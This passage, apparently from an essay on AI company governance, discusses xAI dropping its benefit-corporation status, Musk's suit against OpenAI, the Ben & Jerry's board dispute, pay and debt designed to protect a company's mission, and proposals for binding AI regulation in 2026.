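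xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a protected status and gave it up. It was a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC, from its founding in March 2023, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026). Its stated purpose was a "material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". Nevada asks for more than Delaware does, including a yearly outside assessment and a published report (The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*). But only a director or a large shareholder can go to court over the purpose, as Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Jumps on the Bandwagon of Rich Startups 'Benefiting Humanity'* (2023) explains.

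In May 2024 xAI dropped its status as a public benefit corporation, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* takes the date from state records, and the change got little attention until CNBC reported it in 2025. The company later became part of SpaceX, where Musk has a clear majority of the votes. This hardly counts as drift, since the status had never put anyone but Musk in charge. The case is better evidence of how easily a company can leave a legal form that has no outside guardian.

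### What lawsuits and officials have achieved

The Harvard editors found that shareholders of PBCs have rarely used their right to sue over the mission, and even the MPower suit was about the price. This is unsurprising, since only investors can bring a case and judges defer to the directors.

Securities law may become more useful now that AI companies are listing their shares. American investors can sue a company that misled them about a risk. CNA's *As SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic plan blockbuster IPOs* gives the example of Bank of America, which paid $2.43 billion to settle a suit over its purchase of the investment bank Merrill Lynch. An AI developer could face a similar claim if it told investors that it tested every model for dangerous abilities, and its shares fell when they learned that it had skipped the tests.

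The damages would go to investors, though, and people hurt in an accident would have to bring their own claims. A company can also protect itself by listing the danger in its filings or by promising less. Such suits make safety promises more reliable, but they may also discourage companies from making them.

Musk's case against OpenAI was the largest attempt by a donor to enforce a mission. He wanted the damages to go to OpenAI's nonprofit rather than to himself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). The case failed because he filed too late. The time limits are three years for a breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment (The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*). Suing earlier would also have been difficult, because a donor who sues over the first small change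 has little to complain about.

Attorneys general have the best record of slowing the drift towards profit. Pressure from two of them kept OpenAI's nonprofit in control. But their power came from OpenAI's charitable status. Neither Anthropic nor xAI is controlled by a charity, so an attorney general would have had no comparable power over them.

A settlement with officials can also make it harder for anyone else to object, so if the officials settle for too little, their mistake may go uncorrected. When Musk asked for an order to stop OpenAI's conversion, the judge called such an order "extraordinary and rarely granted". Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* describes her as deeply hesitant to undo the work of public officials.

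### Guardians who do too much

The usual answer to drift is a separate board with real power, and critics usually complain that such boards are too weak. In the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI and Anthropic Put Prophets Before Profits*, law professor Fried (2026) worries that they are too powerful. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission".

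For about twenty years, Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever settled their disagreements in private. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several American states sold their Unilever investments, and the directors and Unilever went to court. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee the permanent right to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories it controls, the opposite of what the directors wanted.

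EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* summarises a paper that calls this "double trouble", because the guardians harmed both the investors and their own mission. The paper puts Unilever's loss in the billions of dollars, though Unilever's shares also suffered in that period from its failed bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer business. The paper finds the same pattern in OpenAI's 2023 crisis, and so in two of the three companies that have had such guardians.

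Ben & Jerry's directors lost because Unilever could still hand over the rights without them, and OpenAI's lost because Microsoft could hire the staff. In both cases the guardians could start a fight but had no means of winning it, so the cases don't show that they had too much power. The arrangement at Ben & Jerry's may also have worked during its twenty quiet years, since the directors may have got their way many times without anyone hearing of it.

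Battilana and her colleagues recommend preventing the fight. They studied IDEES, a French group that helps people into work through temporary jobs and has a structure like OpenAI's. Its chair, Pierre Choux, met directors individually between meetings to explain the social and commercial sides' views to each other. He also invited managers to present their projects to the board, and the directors regularly had dinner together afterwards. Through such habits, OpenAI's directors might have learned how the staff would react to the dismissal. But these habits can't replace a supplier, and the Danish foundations with full overlap suggest that a board that gets too friendly with managers stops checking them.

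### Paying people to protect the mission

If shares turn staff into superstakeholders, a company could change the terms of those shares. Many companies already use performance share units, which deliver more or fewer shares after about three years depending on results. The Harvard editors suggest tying the number of shares to safety.

An engineer who is due 10,000 shares worth $100 each would gain $100,000 if rushing a launch raised the price to $110. If an accident would make her forfeit half of her shares, worth $550,000 at the new price, rushing would have to add more than 18 percentage points to the chance of an accident before she lost money on average, ignoring any fall in the share price. If she would forfeit all of them, it would have to add more than 9 points. She would forfeit nothing if the accident happened in year four.

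The editors see the same problem with timing. Some dangers could take fifteen years to appear, and staff won't accept a job that makes them wait that long for their pay. Somebody must also measure safety, and a board that has already drifted towards profit would be tempted to overrate it. The editors would give the task to an outside body like Anthropic's trust.

A hybrid can also raise money that becomes more expensive if it abandons its mission. A company that sells a corporate social responsibility bond repays the money only if it misses agreed social goals. "Flexible low yield paper" is low-interest debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, reducing existing shareholders' stake. Either could let a startup pay its staff and suppliers more in cash and less in shares.

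The terms for OpenAI's 2024 investors were the reverse of mission-protecting debt, since their money would become debt if the company did *not* become more conventional. That may explain why nobody has financed a leading AI developer with mission-protecting debt. Buyers of such debt have to accept a low return for the sake of the mission, and the editors doubt there are enough of them.

### Rules for every rival

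Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley based their call for outside oversight on OpenAI's crisis. In The Economist in May 2024, six months after voting to dismiss Altman, they wrote that they had joined the board hoping OpenAI's structure could be a model for others. They had come to believe that if any company could have governed itself despite the pressure to make a profit, it would have been OpenAI.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board after the crisis, replied in the same magazine a few days later. They cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had examined more than 30,000 documents and concluded that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. They also said they had found Altman forthcoming.

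If the review was right, the crisis was a dispute about trust and is weaker evidence that profit overrides safety. But the reply does not refute most of Toner and McCauley's argument. They argued that directors could not hold a chief executive to account once investors and staff had a fortune at stake, which would be a problem whatever he had done.

McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest combining law with company structure. Governments could offer lighter rules, public contracts or access to shared technology to developers with strong governance. A stricter version would let only chartered companies build advanced AI. Governments could also appoint one or two directors, which would give regulators information but not control. It is hard to judge which structures deserve these benefits. If Lévesque is right that structure alone changes little, lighter rules would go to companies that behave no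 differently from the rest.

By late 2026, AI developers were asking for binding rules. On 30 November, Dario Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. The same day, Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for developers to prove their safeguards before going further. Rules that bind every developer address the pace set by rivals, which is the one cause of drift that a company's charter cannot control.

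David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", since large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones can't. This objection is strongest against rules that cover every small custom model, and weaker against rules that cover only the few companies that can afford to train leading models.

The companies' arrangements have so far been mostly voluntary. In September they signed an accord at the White House to police themselves. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes it as a national self-governing structure. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject, Axios counted no new laws and no real enforcement. Of the sixteen companies that signed an earlier set of promises to the White House, from 2023, eleven had published nothing by the end of 2024 to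 show that they were protecting their models from theft.

Toner and McCauley also warned that policymakers should write the rules independently of the leading companies. A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 illustrates why. To order a company to stop training, the Commerce Secretary would have to sign a detailed case and persuade a single federal court that a catastrophe was imminent and that nothing milder would prevent it. The order would lapse after 45 days. Wiblin doubts that a credible 10 per cent chance of human extinction within a year would have met this test. The draft would also have barred states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports, though Anthropic has since promised to rewrite that part.
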